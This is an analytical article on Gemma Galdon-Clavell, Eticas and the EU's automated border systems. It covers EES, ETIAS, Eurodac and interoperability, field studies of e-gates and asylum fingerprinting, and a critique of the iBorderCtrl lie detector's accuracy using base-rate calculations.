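# Gemma Galdon-Clavell on border technology, migration and automated decisions

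## Galdon-Clavell, Eticas and the EU's border systems

Gemma Galdon-Clavell (born 1976) is a Spanish policy analyst who works on surveillance, security and the social effects of technology. She founded Eticas, a group that studies and audits algorithms. Her central claim about borders is that running them on data makes checking people a continuous process, and that those who run it must answer for it. A database lets many officials check a traveller before departure, at the gate and years afterwards, often without the traveller knowing, whereas an officer with a stamp checks the traveller once, at a desk.

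Galdon-Clavell wrote her doctorate at the Autonomous University of Barcelona on surveillance, security and urban policy. OpenUM's speaker profile, *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, lists her as a founding partner of Eticas Research & Consulting and a researcher in sociology at the University of Barcelona. Red Encuentros, which also hosted her as a speaker, described her work at Eticas as building data systems that account for legal, social and ethical concerns from conception to use. Eticas later turned towards algorithmic audits, which systematically examine how an automated system works and whom it harms. In 2022 she co-founded an international association of algorithmic auditors.

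She has signed little on borders herself, chiefly a 2017 article in *Nature* and a 2016 conference abstract. The web pages of Eticas carry no author's name, so their arguments belong to the organisation. In the main one, Eticas' *Migration*, the group calls border technology "not just a technical matter" because it changes the politics and the experience of crossing. It warns that booths for reading irises, faces and fingerprints can threaten human rights and open up new forms of discrimination if nobody manages them. Eticas lists three border projects there:

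- A study of the EU's migration databases and their effects on fundamental rights. Eticas gives no title, but the subject and the period fit a report on biometrics that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published in March 2018, according to the catalogue FRA's *Borders and information systems*.
- ABC4EU, on the requirements for a common European system of automated border control. These are the e-gates that read a passport and compare the traveller's face or fingerprints with a stored record before opening.
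- ORIGINS, on the security of "breeder documents", the papers such as birth certificates that people show to obtain a passport.

ORIGINS dealt with a weakness that border gates cannot fix. If someone uses a forged birth certificate to obtain a genuine passport, their face will match the one in the chip, and the gate will open. Chiusi (2026), in *The Seamless Surveillance Machine*, a critical article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes ABC4EU as the project that laid the building blocks for the EU's new Entry/Exit System. Eticas has therefore worked on the design of the automated borders it criticises.

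### Five databases

The EU agency eu-LISA operates the central databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing, known in EU law as "large-scale IT systems". Most of the people recorded in them are not citizens of an EU member state ("third-country nationals"). Several of the systems store biometric data, such as fingerprints or facial images, to identify people.

| System | What it stores | About whom | Who may search it |
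|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Alerts on people and on objects such as stolen passports and cars, with photographs and fingerprints where available | Wanted and missing people, EU citizens among them; third-country nationals under an entry ban or an order to leave | Police, border guards, customs, judicial, visa and immigration authorities |
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Visa applications and decisions, facial images, ten fingerprints | Applicants for short-stay visas; a 2021 reform adds long-stay visas and residence permits | Consulates, border, immigration and asylum authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime |
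| Eurodac | Fingerprints; under the 2024 rules also facial images, names and copies of identity documents | Asylum applicants and people who cross a border irregularly or stay without permission | Asylum and immigration authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime |
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Passport details, facial image, fingerprints, each entry and exit, refusals of entry | Third-country nationals on short stays | Border, visa and immigration authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime |
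| European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), not yet open | Online applications, including education, occupation and answers to security questions, and the resulting decisions | Visa-exempt third-country nationals planning a short stay | A central unit at the border agency Frontex, national units, border and immigration authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime |

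SIS differs from the other systems in a way that bears on Galdon-Clavell's claim, because authorities enter a person in it for a reason specific to that person, such as an arrest warrant. The EES records everyone in a legal category, and nearly all of them have done nothing to attract attention.

Eurodac shows how the use of such a database can widen. It opened in 2003 to establish which member state should handle an asylum claim. Legislators gave police access to it from 2015, and the 2024 rules add facial images and lower the minimum age for taking biometrics from 14 to six. Eticas calls this kind of widening "surveillance creep" and notes that its defenders usually cite crime prevention and the needs of police and courts working across borders. Those needs can be real, but people who gave their fingerprints to claim asylum become subject to police searches that visitors with no file do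 not face.

### A traveller and an asylum seeker

Once ETIAS opens, a Canadian engineer planning a week in Lisbon will first have to fill in an online form and pay a fee. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* gives the fee as €20. Software will compare the answers with SIS, VIS, the EES, Eurodac, Europol's data and Interpol's files. It will also apply a watchlist and screening rules that combine traits such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If nothing matches, the system will issue the authorisation automatically. Most applicants are expected to wait minutes, according to Politis' *ETIAS Delayed Again With No New Launch Date*.

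If there is a match, the file goes to staff at the central unit, who check whether the record really concerns the engineer. If it does, or if doubt remains, a national unit examines the case and decides. The national unit must give reasons for a refusal, and the applicant can appeal in the country that issued it. An approval lasts three years or until the passport expires, and the Belgian Immigration Office describes a valid ETIAS as a condition of both entry and stay.

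On a first visit, an officer or a kiosk at Lisbon airport reads the passport, photographs the engineer's face and takes four fingerprints for the EES, while SIS is searched. The EES then opens a file and counts the days, since a visitor may stay for 90 days in any 180. It records the exit on departure and keeps the file for three years after the last exit. If it has no exit on record, it keeps the file for five years and adds the engineer to a list of overstayers. On the next trip, a gate or an officer only has to match the face or fingerprints to the file.

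When a Syrian reaches a Greek island by boat and asks for asylum, officials take fingerprints and, under the new rules, a facial image, and send them to Eurodac within 72 hours. Eurodac compares them with the records of every other participating state. A match with an earlier record in Bulgaria, for example, may mean that Bulgaria has to handle the claim. Officials also search VIS, because a country that issued the applicant a visa may be responsible, and SIS, for security alerts. After an interview, an official decides whether the applicant needs protection, based on evidence the databases do not hold. Eurodac keeps the record of the application for ten years unless the person becomes an EU citizen first.

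The engineer gave data to take a holiday and can stay at home if the terms seem too intrusive, but the Syrian has no such choice. A wrong match means a delay or a lost trip for the engineer, but it can send the Syrian to a different country.

### Where the records meet

Two 2019 EU regulations connect these systems, an arrangement called interoperability. FRA summarises the aim as fast and easy access to information about third-country nationals. A search portal lets an official query several databases at once, and a shared matching service compares fingerprints and faces across them. The common identity repository brings together names, passport details and biometrics, and a multiple-identity detector searches for files that may belong to the same person. eu-LISA is introducing the parts in stages.

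A visitor might enter without a visa and later ask for asylum. The EES would hold the name as spelled in the passport, while Eurodac would hold the spelling an official wrote down at registration. Because the fingerprints match but the names differ, the detector links the two files and marks the link for checking, and an official must decide whether the difference is innocent or a sign of fraud. The same mechanism also catches real deception. Wahl (2026), in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*, describes a case in Romania in which the EES exposed a person travelling under two identities after several refusals of entry.

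Before interoperability, a misspelt name or a wrong fingerprint match could stay inside one database, but linking files risks spreading the mistake to a border guard, a consulate and a police patrol. Eticas objected that the lie-detection project iBorderCtrl put the burden of proof on the person the system had misidentified. A traveller affected by a wrong link between two files may be in a similar position, and may not know that the link exists.

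The repository also allows identity checks away from the border. Where national law permits, police can fingerprint someone they have stopped and search the repository to identify them. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, counted five large databases behind the repository. At the time of its report, national authorities had apparently made little progress in buying the equipment for these checks, and Statewatch saw the delay as a chance to demand equality and data protection assessments first. Legislators did have some advice on rights from FRA, which issued an opinion on ETIAS in July 2017 and one on interoperability in April 2018, a year before the interoperability regulations passed. FRA was assessing proposals in both cases, so it could not measure how the finished systems affect people.

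### Verifying, assessing and deciding

People who argue about "AI at the border" often conflate three functions that fail in different ways. Verifying identity means checking whether the person at the gate is the person in the record. This has a factual answer, and an officer with the passport in hand can usually correct an error within minutes. Searching a whole database to identify an unknown person is harder, because each extra record adds another chance of a false positive, where someone is wrongly matched or flagged.

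Automated risk assessment, such as the ETIAS screening rules, estimates what people might do and rates or flags them by traits they share with others. Its errors are hard to find because an applicant who stays at home after a refusal can't prove the estimate wrong.

Deciding an application is a legal act that grants or refuses something and that a person can contest. In ETIAS, software alone can approve an application, but only a national unit can refuse one, and the law forbids that unit to refuse automatically because a risk rule produced a match. How much this protects applicants depends on whether the official re-examines the case or just confirms the flag.

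*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) groups the systems a little differently, into biometric identification and verification, risk assessment, border monitoring, and a fourth type for polygraphs and emotion detectors. It has no separate type for the decision, which needs separate treatment here because a high score for face matching isn't evidence that a risk rule is sound or that a refusal is fair.

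Even the most reliable function produces many errors at this scale. Matija Kontak, a researcher at the University of Zagreb, told Chiusi that a small error rate across millions of crossings would give "many thousands of persons" an unpleasant experience. Wahl reports that by the end of March 2026 the EES had recorded more than 45 million crossings, and over 24,000 people had been refused entry. At a hypothetical error rate of one check in a thousand, 45 million crossings would produce 45,000 errors, nearly twice the number of refusals. Most would presumably lead to a second check by an officer.

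### The position at the end of 2026

The EES began replacing passport stamps on 12 October 2025. Four days earlier, FRA had issued guidance for border post managers on matters such as communicating clearly and collecting biometrics in a dignified way. The guidance drew on fieldwork at ten crossing points in six countries. In *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026), the European Commission declared the system fully operational on 10 April 2026 at all external crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland, and promised shorter waits.

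Although the Entry/Exit System (EES) was described as "fully operational", states kept some flexibility until September (Agence Europe, 2026, *‘Entry/Exit system’ becomes fully operational in Schengen area*). In July the EU rejected requests from airports and airlines to suspend the system, but acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*). When the flexibility ran out, Prague reported queues of 150 minutes, and the time needed for each passenger rose from 20 seconds to 90 (Corry, 2026, *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*). A week later, despite the Commission's earlier refusal to grant extensions, officials informally allowed nine countries to postpone full biometric checks with no end date (Liang, 2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*). At the start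 of December, the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*).

These complaints are about delays, and most come from companies that lose money when passengers miss flights. Queue lengths don't measure wrong matches or wrong overstay records, which would test Galdon-Clavell and Eticas's concerns more directly. The partial rollout also creates a separate problem, because when a border post skips the biometrics, the next gate has no stored face or fingerprint to compare.

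The new rules in the 2024 Eurodac regulation apply from 12 June 2026. Besides adding facial images and lowering the age limit, they let authorities flag a record when a security check suggests that the person could be a threat. They also extend the storage period for data on people caught crossing a border irregularly from 18 months to five years.

ETIAS has no start date. The EU removed the planned launch date, the last quarter of 2026, from the official website, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. By 12 August the launch had been postponed indefinitely, Euronews reported in *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). In *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, Corry (2026) attributed the delay to the EES, on which ETIAS depends technically. Corry also reported that Frontex and a travel agents'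 association had found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers, although nobody can yet apply for the permit.

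## Surveys, interviews and observation at borders

Galdon-Clavell's published evidence on borders comes from one three-year field study by Eticas of Smart Borders, the EU plan that led to the EES. She described the study in *Protect rights at automated borders* (2017), a three-page article in *Nature* reprinted by the website DataEthics. The team surveyed more than 1,500 passengers and held focus groups with border guards at two airports. It also observed crossings and interviewed travellers and staff at 18 border posts, embassies and visa offices.

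The article includes no questionnaire, response rate or percentages. It describes what people told the researchers but rarely gives the number who said it, and it gives no error rate for the gates. It is most useful as a list of problems to look for, several of which later studies also found.

### Who the gates suit

Guards told the researchers that frequent travellers, usually young or middle-aged, affluent and comfortable with technology, use e-gates happily and have few problems. They said older people and occasional travellers are more cautious. The passenger survey could have tested this impression, but Galdon-Clavell doesn't break the answers down by age or income. Many elderly passengers declined the questionnaire, and some handed it to a younger companion, saying they did not understand technology. The survey therefore probably missed many of the people who struggle most with the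 gates.

Signs were often confusing, and first-time users asked guards why they had to leave fingerprints and what would happen to them. Galdon-Clavell blamed the design, arguing that if engineers build a gate for experienced travellers, those travellers get most of the time savings. She also wrote that automation had demoted guards to queue managers, who could not help passengers because they had received little training or information about the new system.

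Her claim about a "two-tiered border policy" has less evidence behind it. Airports were adding VIP lounges and priority lanes but did not let the researchers into them, so the team saw only the ordinary queue. She said that travellers who preregister, share more data and pay can cross more easily, and she worried that wealthy people might be able to pay to avoid suspicion. For the point about preregistration, she cited a 2011 criminology article, not her own survey. The digital rights group Access Now similarly criticised the EU's proposed Registered Travellers Programme in *Smart Borders*, calling it a paid-for fast lane.

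That programme would have vetted applicants extensively first, as Access Now itself pointed out. A preregistered traveller is checked earlier and more thoroughly instead of at the border, and a priority lane shortens the wait for a check that still takes place. In both cases travellers pay for time and comfort, which is unequal treatment but does not exempt them from suspicion.

### Trust in machines, and their mistakes

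Travellers said that a machine felt less aggressive than an official evaluating them, and they believed automated systems were less likely to discriminate, a finding that conflicts with the rest of the article. Guards also welcomed the gates' impersonal character, but insisted that people are better at spotting suspicious behaviour.

Other surveys from the period found similar goodwill. In a 2015 pilot of the Smart Borders technology, half the travellers gave feedback, and 89% of those were satisfied or very satisfied, according to eu-LISA's *Smart Borders the results in brief*. In a separate survey that summer, FRA conducted more than a thousand interviews at seven crossing points, as Biometric Update reported in *EU agency to release research on fundamental rights concerns regarding biometrics*. About four in ten of the non-EU travellers were very comfortable with giving fingerprints, but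 they worried about wrong data, according to *Do travellers to the EU trust fingerprinting?* (2015), a summary carried by the European Ombudsman's network.

These answers measure how travellers feel about machines, and travellers can't see error rates. In later guidance for managers of the EES, FRA warns that biometric matching can be less reliable for children, older people and people of colour. A passenger who has had bad experiences with officers may reasonably prefer the gate, but this doesn't show that the gate treats everyone alike.

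Guards had seen gates wrongly admit some travellers and wrongly reject others. Some gates let through passengers who were using another person's passport, and one mistook a portrait on a T-shirt for the traveller's face. Visa staff at embassies described earlier problems with the data. They had to transcribe names from non-European alphabets, and databases were not always updated when people changed their names on marriage. Passengers feared that a mistake in their data would be hard to correct. Galdon-Clavell argued that people know how to negotiate with an official who wrongly accuses them, but that no such process existed for false positives generated by technology. She contrasted this with the United States, which had set up a redress programme by 2007, mainly for travellers misidentified as being on no-fly lists. Her claim is too broad as a statement of law, since people in the EU could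 already ask an authority to correct their records, but it is fairer as a description of someone stuck at a gate, for whom a written request comes too late.

### Automatic checks and the Schengen Borders Code

Her legal argument concerned EU citizens. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for its external borders, then provided for a minimum check in which guards quickly verified a citizen's travel document against records of stolen, misappropriated, lost and invalidated documents. Guards could consult security databases only on a "non-systematic basis". She argued that automatic checks are systematic by definition, so automating borders means treating every citizen as a potential threat and ignoring a legal guarantee against suspicion without serious cause.

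Automatic checks are not necessarily systematic, which weakens the article's argument. Engineers could program a gate to check every passport against the list of stolen documents, as the Code allowed, and to query security databases only for a random sample. Whether a gate broke the Code depended on what it searched, and the article identifies no gate that searched more than the Code allowed. Her complaint that travellers do not know which checks a gate performs is harder to answer.

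The law was already changing when she published. Members of the European Parliament had voted for systematic checks on 16 February 2017, in the resolution *Reinforcement of checks against relevant databases at external borders* (2017). On 15 March, within weeks of the article, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2017/458* (2017). It requires guards to check EU citizens on entry and exit against SIS and Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents, and to verify that they pose no threat to matters such as internal security. Legislators justified the change by citing foreign terrorist fighters, many of them EU citizens, and mentioned automatic gates as a possible way to keep the checks fast.

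States could still check citizens selectively if full checks would disrupt traffic too much and a risk assessment supported the relaxation. At airports this option lasted six months from 7 April 2017, with up to 18 months more for airports with particular infrastructure problems. The exception thus depended on the length of the queue and had little to do with a citizen's right to avoid suspicion. A state could also classify its risk assessment, which left travellers no better informed.

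After the regulation, nobody could argue that a gate broke the Code merely by checking every citizen against SIS. Galdon-Clavell's objection still applies as a criticism of the new rule, because legislators removed a protection that she considered important. The Code's duties to respect dignity, avoid discrimination and act proportionately remained, and she had said that these were difficult, though possible, to build into a computer system. One argument for the wider checks, noted by FRA, is that searching SIS at exit could help guards find missing or abducted children before someone takes them out of the country.

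### "Under watchful eyes"

FRA's *Under watchful eyes* (2018) is a better source on people seeking asylum, who have little in common with airport passengers. Its methodological annex confirms that it is the study of migration databases that Eticas lists among its projects. Eticas and the Spanish Research Council carried out the fieldwork in 2016, with partner teams in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Galdon-Clavell was one of four project coordinators. FRA wrote the interview questions, and its research network had mapped national practice in 2015, so the report's conclusions are FRA's.

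| Method | Participants | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 160 officials, lawyers and other practitioners | The six member states |
| Interviews | 104 asylum seekers, migrants and others with data in the systems | The six member states |
| Interviews | 22 experts in technology, biometrics or fundamental rights | Various institutions |
| Survey | 160 border guards | One crossing point in each of the six states |
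| Survey | 137 staff handling visa applications | Algeria, Nigeria, Thailand and Ukraine |
| Survey | 584 visa applicants | Algeria, Nigeria, Thailand and Ukraine |

The two bodies of fieldwork may overlap. The *Nature* article mentions work with FRA and visits to embassies, and Eticas was doing both in 2016. Agreement between the article and the report, such as on misspelt names, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

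#### Wrong records

FRA asked border guards whether they or a colleague had come across inaccurate or outdated personal data in the systems. For VIS, 69% said this happened sometimes or often. The figure was 64% for SIS and 47% for Eurodac, though only 63 guards answered about Eurodac. Among consular staff, slightly more than half reported wrong matches or inaccurate data in VIS, and more than 40% did so for SIS. More than 60% of guards had also failed at least once in the past year to find someone in VIS who should have been recorded there.

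The survey shows that people using the databases were familiar with errors, but not how many travellers those errors affected. A guard who had once heard from a colleague about a single misspelt name could answer "sometimes", so 69% of guards could report errors even if only a very small share of records were wrong.

The interviews show the effects of a single error more clearly. A legal adviser in Sweden described Afghan clients whom officials in other countries had registered without an interpreter. Many could not read Latin letters, and most, if asked their age, answered by the Persian calendar. When they later gave Swedish officials a different name or birth date, the officials suspected them of hiding their identity and typically treated the earlier registration as correct. Some children were recorded as adults, which made a transfer to the first country more likely. The mistakes could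 then pass into refugee travel documents and make it harder to prove family ties.

Fingerprints are supposed to prevent such confusion, and the officials FRA interviewed considered them very effective. But if a wrong name or age is recorded with the fingerprints, a correct match can make that error more credible. The match itself is also hard to challenge. FRA cites a 2011 case in which the High Court of England and Wales held that a Eurodac match normally needs no corroboration, so the asylum applicants had to disprove it.

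#### Fingerprints and force

Visa applicants generally said staff treated them with respect when taking their fingerprints. About three-quarters of them were still waiting for a decision, which may have discouraged complaints. Some people could not give usable prints because of manual work, age, disability or the texture of their skin. An asylum seeker in Sweden, who had the same skin problem as her father, said an officer's repeated attempts to take her prints made her feel like a criminal. FRA found that officials sometimes suspected people without usable prints of damaging their fingertips on purpose.

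A minority refused to be fingerprinted, often because a Eurodac record could get them sent back to a country they only wanted to pass through. At the reception centre in Pozzallo, Sicily, about 200 of some 7,000 people had refused by June 2016. The European Commission was pressing Italy to fingerprint everyone and to change its laws to allow force where necessary.

Several interviewees described violence. An 18-year-old Afghan said that police in Bulgaria gave another man in the queue an electric shock for failing to report his escape. Asylum seekers described beatings in Hungary, and two people who had landed in Sicily said officers withheld food, water and shelter until people gave their fingerprints. Some officers confirmed that force had been used. Police in Taranto denied using it, and the researchers found no cases of disproportionate force in Belgium, Germany or Sweden.

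The team set out to interview people whose rights had been affected by the use of their data, and found them partly through support organisations. This is a sensible way to learn what can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens. Many accounts also concerned countries outside the six where the researchers worked. Even so, several organisations, including Amnesty International, independently reported similar abuse, and FRA concluded that it was hard to imagine a justification for using force solely to obtain fingerprints for Eurodac.

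Some people feared that their fingerprints would reach the government they had fled. EU rules generally forbid authorities to tell another country that someone has applied for asylum there, but FRA found that officials did not always follow these rules. This fear can keep people from cooperating even if no one shares the data.

#### Children

Seven of the interviewees were 16 or 17. An unaccompanied child in Spain said one police officer held his chin while another gripped his wrist to take his prints. Spanish officials, however, said they did not use force in practice. Elsewhere the researchers watched officers take extra time with children, and a Belgian official described turning the scan into a game.

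Children's fingerprints change as they grow, and FRA warned that wrong matches become more likely when more than five years separate the two scans. It recommended that fingerprint experts verify every match made after such a gap. This advice is more pressing now that Eurodac can hold the prints of six-year-olds for up to ten years.

The same systems can protect children. Of the 97,117 missing people listed in SIS in 2016, 65,370 were children. Of the guards surveyed, 36% had met at least one child with a missing-person alert in the previous year. Officials told the researchers that these alerts had helped them find children.

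### The Entry/Exit System before and after its launch

FRA did fieldwork at borders again between May and September 2024 to prepare *Entry/Exit System* (2025), its guidance for border guards, and the companion guide for managers. The summary gives the number of crossing points as ten, but the methods section lists nine. Researchers surveyed 177 guards there and interviewed 61 shift leaders, 25 other people working at or around the posts, and 30 national officials and experts. The EES was not yet in operation, so participants could report on existing databases and e-gates but only predict how the new system would work.

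This time FRA asked how often guards had encountered mistakes in SIS or other databases in the past year. Of the guards, 27% said more than six times and about one in five said two to five times. This question is more informative than the one from 2016, but the two surveys cannot be used to identify a trend because the wording changed and only Rome's Fiumicino airport appears in both samples.

The 2024 research supports Galdon-Clavell's view that e-gates suit some travellers better than others, though the groups differ from those she describes. Families with children under 12 could not use the gates at airports without splitting up, and people in wheelchairs found them largely impractical, problems that have little to do with wealth or frequent flying.

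The findings also supported her concern about information and training. Seven of the nine posts had no information boards or leaflets at the first check. More than a third of guards wanted training in taking biometrics from people with special needs, and 45% wanted guidance on asylum applicants and the EES. The guards were more positive about queues than she had been. Of those with experience of e-gates, 79% said that on-site guidance from queue managers helped passengers move through. A shift leader in Warsaw also expected the EES to save time, because software would count the days of a visitor's stay instead of officers adding up stamps.

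That count goes wrong if the system misses an exit. In October 2026, a guard at Marseille airport stopped the British novelist Jojo Moyes as an overstayer, although she had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months. The EES had not properly logged her departure from Portugal in May, so it had kept counting days. A senior officer warned her that she risked a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she returned before someone corrected the record, Pasola reported for Which? in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*.

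Dozens of readers had sent Which? similar stories. Guards on the border between Serbia and Romania held one traveller for two hours over a missing entry record. An officer at Schiphol told another traveller that the gates had rejected his passport because he had several EES files and the gates could not determine which to search. *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (Euronews, 2026) also describes unrecorded exits that led to false overstay records. *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (Rowland, 2026) reports threats of fines and bans against other Britons.

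One possible cause is the flexibility meant to shorten queues. Macdonald (2026) reports in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities had to switch the EES off when too many passengers arrived at once. If an officer records an exit in an older system and the two systems do not exchange data properly, the EES may still show the traveller as present. Nobody has shown that this happened to Moyes. The published cases come from people who contacted journalists or a consumer group, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fault is. The "thousands" in Pasola's headline is a warning about how many people it could affect.

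They do support what passengers told Galdon-Clavell's team about correcting mistakes. Under the old system, Moyes could have shown the guard in Marseille a passport stamp. Frommer's article *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* reports that she hired an immigration lawyer, and that Portuguese officials asked for a lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of departure, such as boarding cards. In its guidance, FRA had told managers to train staff to give travellers a chance to disprove an overstay.

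## Case studies of risk scoring and lie detection

Eticas's criticism of risk scoring and lie detection is based on reading rather than fieldwork. It appears on two unsigned Eticas Foundation web pages, a general one on border data and a short entry on a lie-detection project, titled *iBorderCtrl*. Neither page reports an interview, a survey or a test of a system. *iBorderCtrl* draws mostly on a 2019 AlgorithmWatch publication, so agreement between the two groups isn't independent confirmation.

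A critic who has only documents can find a flaw in a system's logic before the system harms anyone. But documents rarely show how often a system goes wrong in use, and most of the harms Eticas describes are predictions.

### Biased rules, stigma and surveillance creep

Eticas calls the rules that link data to risk in automated risk assessment "intuitively constructed" and warns that they can carry racial, ethnic or geographic bias against innocent people. If officers have searched travellers from one city more often than others, they will have found more violations among them, even if violations are equally common among travellers from every city. A risk rule based on the officers' records will then send still more travellers from that city for checks.

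The mechanism is plausible, but Eticas gives no figures or example of such a rule. It also applies the argument to SIS, where authorities list each person for a specific reason. Bias can affect whom they list, but a warning about rules fits ETIAS much better. Neither Eticas page mentions ETIAS, and Galdon-Clavell's *Nature* article appeared a year before legislators adopted the ETIAS regulation.

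Eticas, which still describes the EES as a proposal, also objects that the system requires more data from third-country nationals and could therefore add to stigma and to discrimination by country of origin. The EES does require more data from them, since EU citizens give it none, but the stigma is a prediction. The claim about country of origin is weakened by the fact that border law has always treated citizens and foreigners differently, and that American and Brazilian tourists give the EES the same data. Figures showing that officers pull aside visitors of some nationalities more often after the same EES result would support the claim, but Eticas has none.

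The evidence for surveillance creep is better. Police did later gain access to Eurodac, though Eticas does not identify anyone they wrongly investigated as a result. The EES and ETIAS are weaker examples because their founding laws already allowed police access. That access isn't a gradual departure from the original purpose, though people may still object to it.

### How iBorderCtrl was meant to work

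iBorderCtrl was a research project on automated checks at land borders. The EU paid its whole budget of €4,501,877.50, and it ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. The Greek project partner KEMEA gives the same dates in KEMEA's *i-BORDER Ctrl*.

The project began in 2016, but the Eticas Foundation's border page wrongly says the system was "first tested in 2016" in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. In January 2019, *AI-controlled checks to boost security* said that trials would begin soon at four crossing points in those countries. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the final report from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, covers March 2018 to August 2019 and describes pilots in two phases. Eticas also credits the software to the firm European Dynamics, although the lie detector came from Manchester Metropolitan University.

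In the first of two stages, before the trip, a traveller would enter personal details in an app, upload documents such as a passport and hotel booking, and answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. Software would analyse the traveller's face for signs of deceit, and the app would issue a QR code. With the traveller's consent, another module could collect data from their Twitter account.

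At the border, an officer would scan the code, check the documents and compare the traveller's face, fingerprints and palm veins. The officer would also see a risk score that combined the lie test with the other checks. Low-risk travellers would get a brief review and the rest a more detailed one. According to CORDIS, the original plan also included lie detection while the officer questioned the traveller.

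The lie detector, Silent Talker, looks for combinations of small movements because no single movement reliably gives a liar away. Its developers explain the method in a conference paper, O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. The software tracks 38 features, such as whether the left eye is half closed, and a neural network gives each usable second of video a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the average of those seconds:

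D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the scores for the individual seconds, and n is the number of scores. The software classifies an answer as deceptive if its average score is +0.05 or higher, as truthful if it is −0.05 or lower, and leaves it unclassified if it falls in between. An answer therefore needs to score only slightly towards deception to count as a lie. The developers chose these cut-offs by hand from their experimental data.

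### The developers' test

O'Shea and colleagues tested the detector on 32 people and told 17 of them to lie. Everyone packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items. The liars also received a false identity, and an assistant hid a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs, in their perfume box. A still picture of a border guard then asked 13 questions in a synthetic voice, while a researcher controlled the pace from another screen. Twenty-two participants were men and 22 were white Europeans, although the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU.

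The detector was correct about 96% of the time when video of the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. That figure is a poor guide to accuracy at a border, where nearly every traveller is new to the system. For people the detector had not seen before, accuracy fell to 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truthful participants.

Those averages come from nine runs, each tested on one liar and one truthful person held back from training. Results for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. Since each percentage describes a single person, it must be a share of that person's answers or video segments. If a simple majority had decided each verdict, the detector would have classified 13 of the 18 cases correctly and three wrongly, with two ties. "About three-quarters" is therefore a fair summary of the results, but they cover very few people. The developers presented the work as a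 first stage and acknowledged that they had too little training data.

### What 75% accuracy means at a border

The usefulness of a lie detector depends heavily on how many travellers lie. Suppose 10,000 people take the test, 10 of them are lying, and the test is right 75% of the time for both liars and truthful people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
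| Truthful | 2,497.5 | 7,492.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 2,505 | 7,495 | 10,000 |

The test catches seven or eight liars and flags about 2,500 truthful people, so about 0.3% of those flagged have lied. For half the flags to be correct while the test catches the same number of liars, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand truthful travellers.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, reached the same conclusion using the developers' own accuracy rates. They applied Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a flagged person is lying:

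P(lie | flag) = P(flag | lie) × P(lie) / P(flag)

P(flag) includes both correct and false flags. If one traveller in a thousand lies, the share of flags that are correct is again 0.3%. If 5% lie, it rises to 13.69%, and about a quarter of all travellers would have to lie before half the flags were correct.

The test would still find three times as many liars as random selection, since officers who picked 2,505 of the 10,000 travellers at random would expect to find two or three. That could justify using it to choose people for a quick and harmless second check. But if each check took five minutes, checking everyone flagged would take officers more than 200 hours, and iBorderCtrl was supposed to speed up crossings. The two or three liars the test missed might also get a lighter check than before.

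The tripling also depends on the laboratory accuracy holding at a border, which Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik doubt. The training data contained many video segments but came from only about 30 people, so the network may have learned their individual habits. One of the 38 features was the participant's gender. Truthful people may also show strain when the answer matters, because they too are trying to appear honest. The volunteers could pretend to smuggle drugs without risking arrest or a missed family visit.

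Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also describe how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested voice-analysis software as a lie detector for three years, spent £2.4 million and concluded that it wasn't useful. The failure of voice analysis is weak evidence about whether faces reveal lies, but it does show why a vendor's accuracy figure needs a trial with real claimants or travellers.

A higher rate of lying would make the flags more reliable, but it wouldn't make every use acceptable. If a quarter of the people in a group of asylum interviews lied about something, half the flags would be correct, but a false positive could still contribute to sending someone back to danger. A lie about a travel route also doesn't prove that a person is safe at home. FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) lists asylum decisions among the sensitive areas where AI can profoundly affect fundamental rights.

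### The burden of proof and the officer

The calculation strongly supports Eticas's objection about false positives. Eticas also says that iBorderCtrl treats people as objects, stigmatises those it flags and leaves them to prove the result wrong. Proving this would be harder than disputing a record. Jojo Moyes could use boarding cards to challenge the false overstay record in the EES, but no document could show that a blink was not a sign of lying. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament whom AlgorithmWatch quotes, said that even the developers did not know what the system took as signs of deception.

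The developers answer that a person stays in control. CORDIS describes the risk score as support for the border guard's decision, and Eticas acknowledges this "human-in-the-loop principle" in its own entry. A flagged traveller gets a longer check and a chance to explain, so the software alone cannot refuse anyone entry. Eticas is therefore wrong if it means that flagged travellers must formally prove their innocence, but a flag could still make the officer harder to convince.

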